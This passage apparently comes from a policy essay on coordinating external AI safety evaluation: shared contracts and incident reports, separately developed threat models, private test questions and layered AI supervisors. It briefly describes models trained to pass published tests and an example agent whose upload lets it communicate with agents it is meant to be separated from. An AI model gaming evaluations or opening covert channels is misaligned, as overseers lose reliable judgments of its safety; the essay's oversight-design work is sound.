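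Thurnherr and colleagues make a similar distinction for the EU AI Office and Britain's institute. They suggest that the two agree on evaluation metrics and exchange information about incidents, but work separately where confidentiality or different priorities require it. They give exploratory research on future trends as an example of work that may be better done separately. This is sensible because evaluators decide what to look for using threat models, which are accounts of how an AI system might cause harm. If they all start from the same one, they may all fail to test for a danger it leaves out.

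| Activity | Recommended approach |
|---|---|
| Contracts, forms and definitions | Share |
| Incident reports | Share, with room for each overseer's own questions |
| Scoring methods | Share for comparisons, but allow others |
| Threat models | Develop separately, then compare |
| Test questions | Keep some private |
| Verdicts and risk thresholds | Decide separately |

Contracts are an easy place to start. Charnock and colleagues recommend templates, so that each evaluator and developer don't have to draft an agreement from scratch. They also recommend a company liaison to coordinate the review. The AI Evaluator Forum wants terms on access and independence to become standard, and reports early adoption of its own terms. Common terms needn't make evaluators think alike, as long as each evaluator remains free to choose its methods.

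Sharing incident reports may even improve overseers' separate judgments, because an overseer can't judge an incident it never hears about. *Safer together*, published by the OECD's AI policy observatory, recommends that the international network of institutes set up protocols for sharing data when AI systems fail. It also encourages institutes to specialise, which suits most risks but not the worst ones.

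Test questions are different, because developers can train models to pass tests they have seen. Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, report that companies now organise whole development processes around standardised tests and benchmarks. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods do too little to protect evaluators' privacy.

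Organisations can share some tests without making them public. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests that AI companies give their internal tests to outside bodies, which would run them and publish the results but keep the questions private. It cites Euro NCAP, which has published standardised crash-test ratings for cars since 1997. A car built to do well in a crash test will usually protect people in similar crashes, but a model that has learned to refuse 600 published virology questions may still answer a new one. AI overseers should therefore use standard tests to compare models and private tests to decide whether a model is safe.

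Independent review probably helps most with questions of judgment, even when the decision is small. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) considers an AI agent that uploads a message to a shared software service during a test. One supervisor might check whether the agent has permission, while another might notice that the upload lets it communicate with agents it is supposed to work separately from. The paper acknowledges that several assessments take more computing, human effort and time than one. But for a decision this small, a second opinion from an AI supervisor may cost only a few cents and delay the agent by seconds, so it can be worthwhile even when the harm at stake is far below the billions needed to justify a second review of a whole model.
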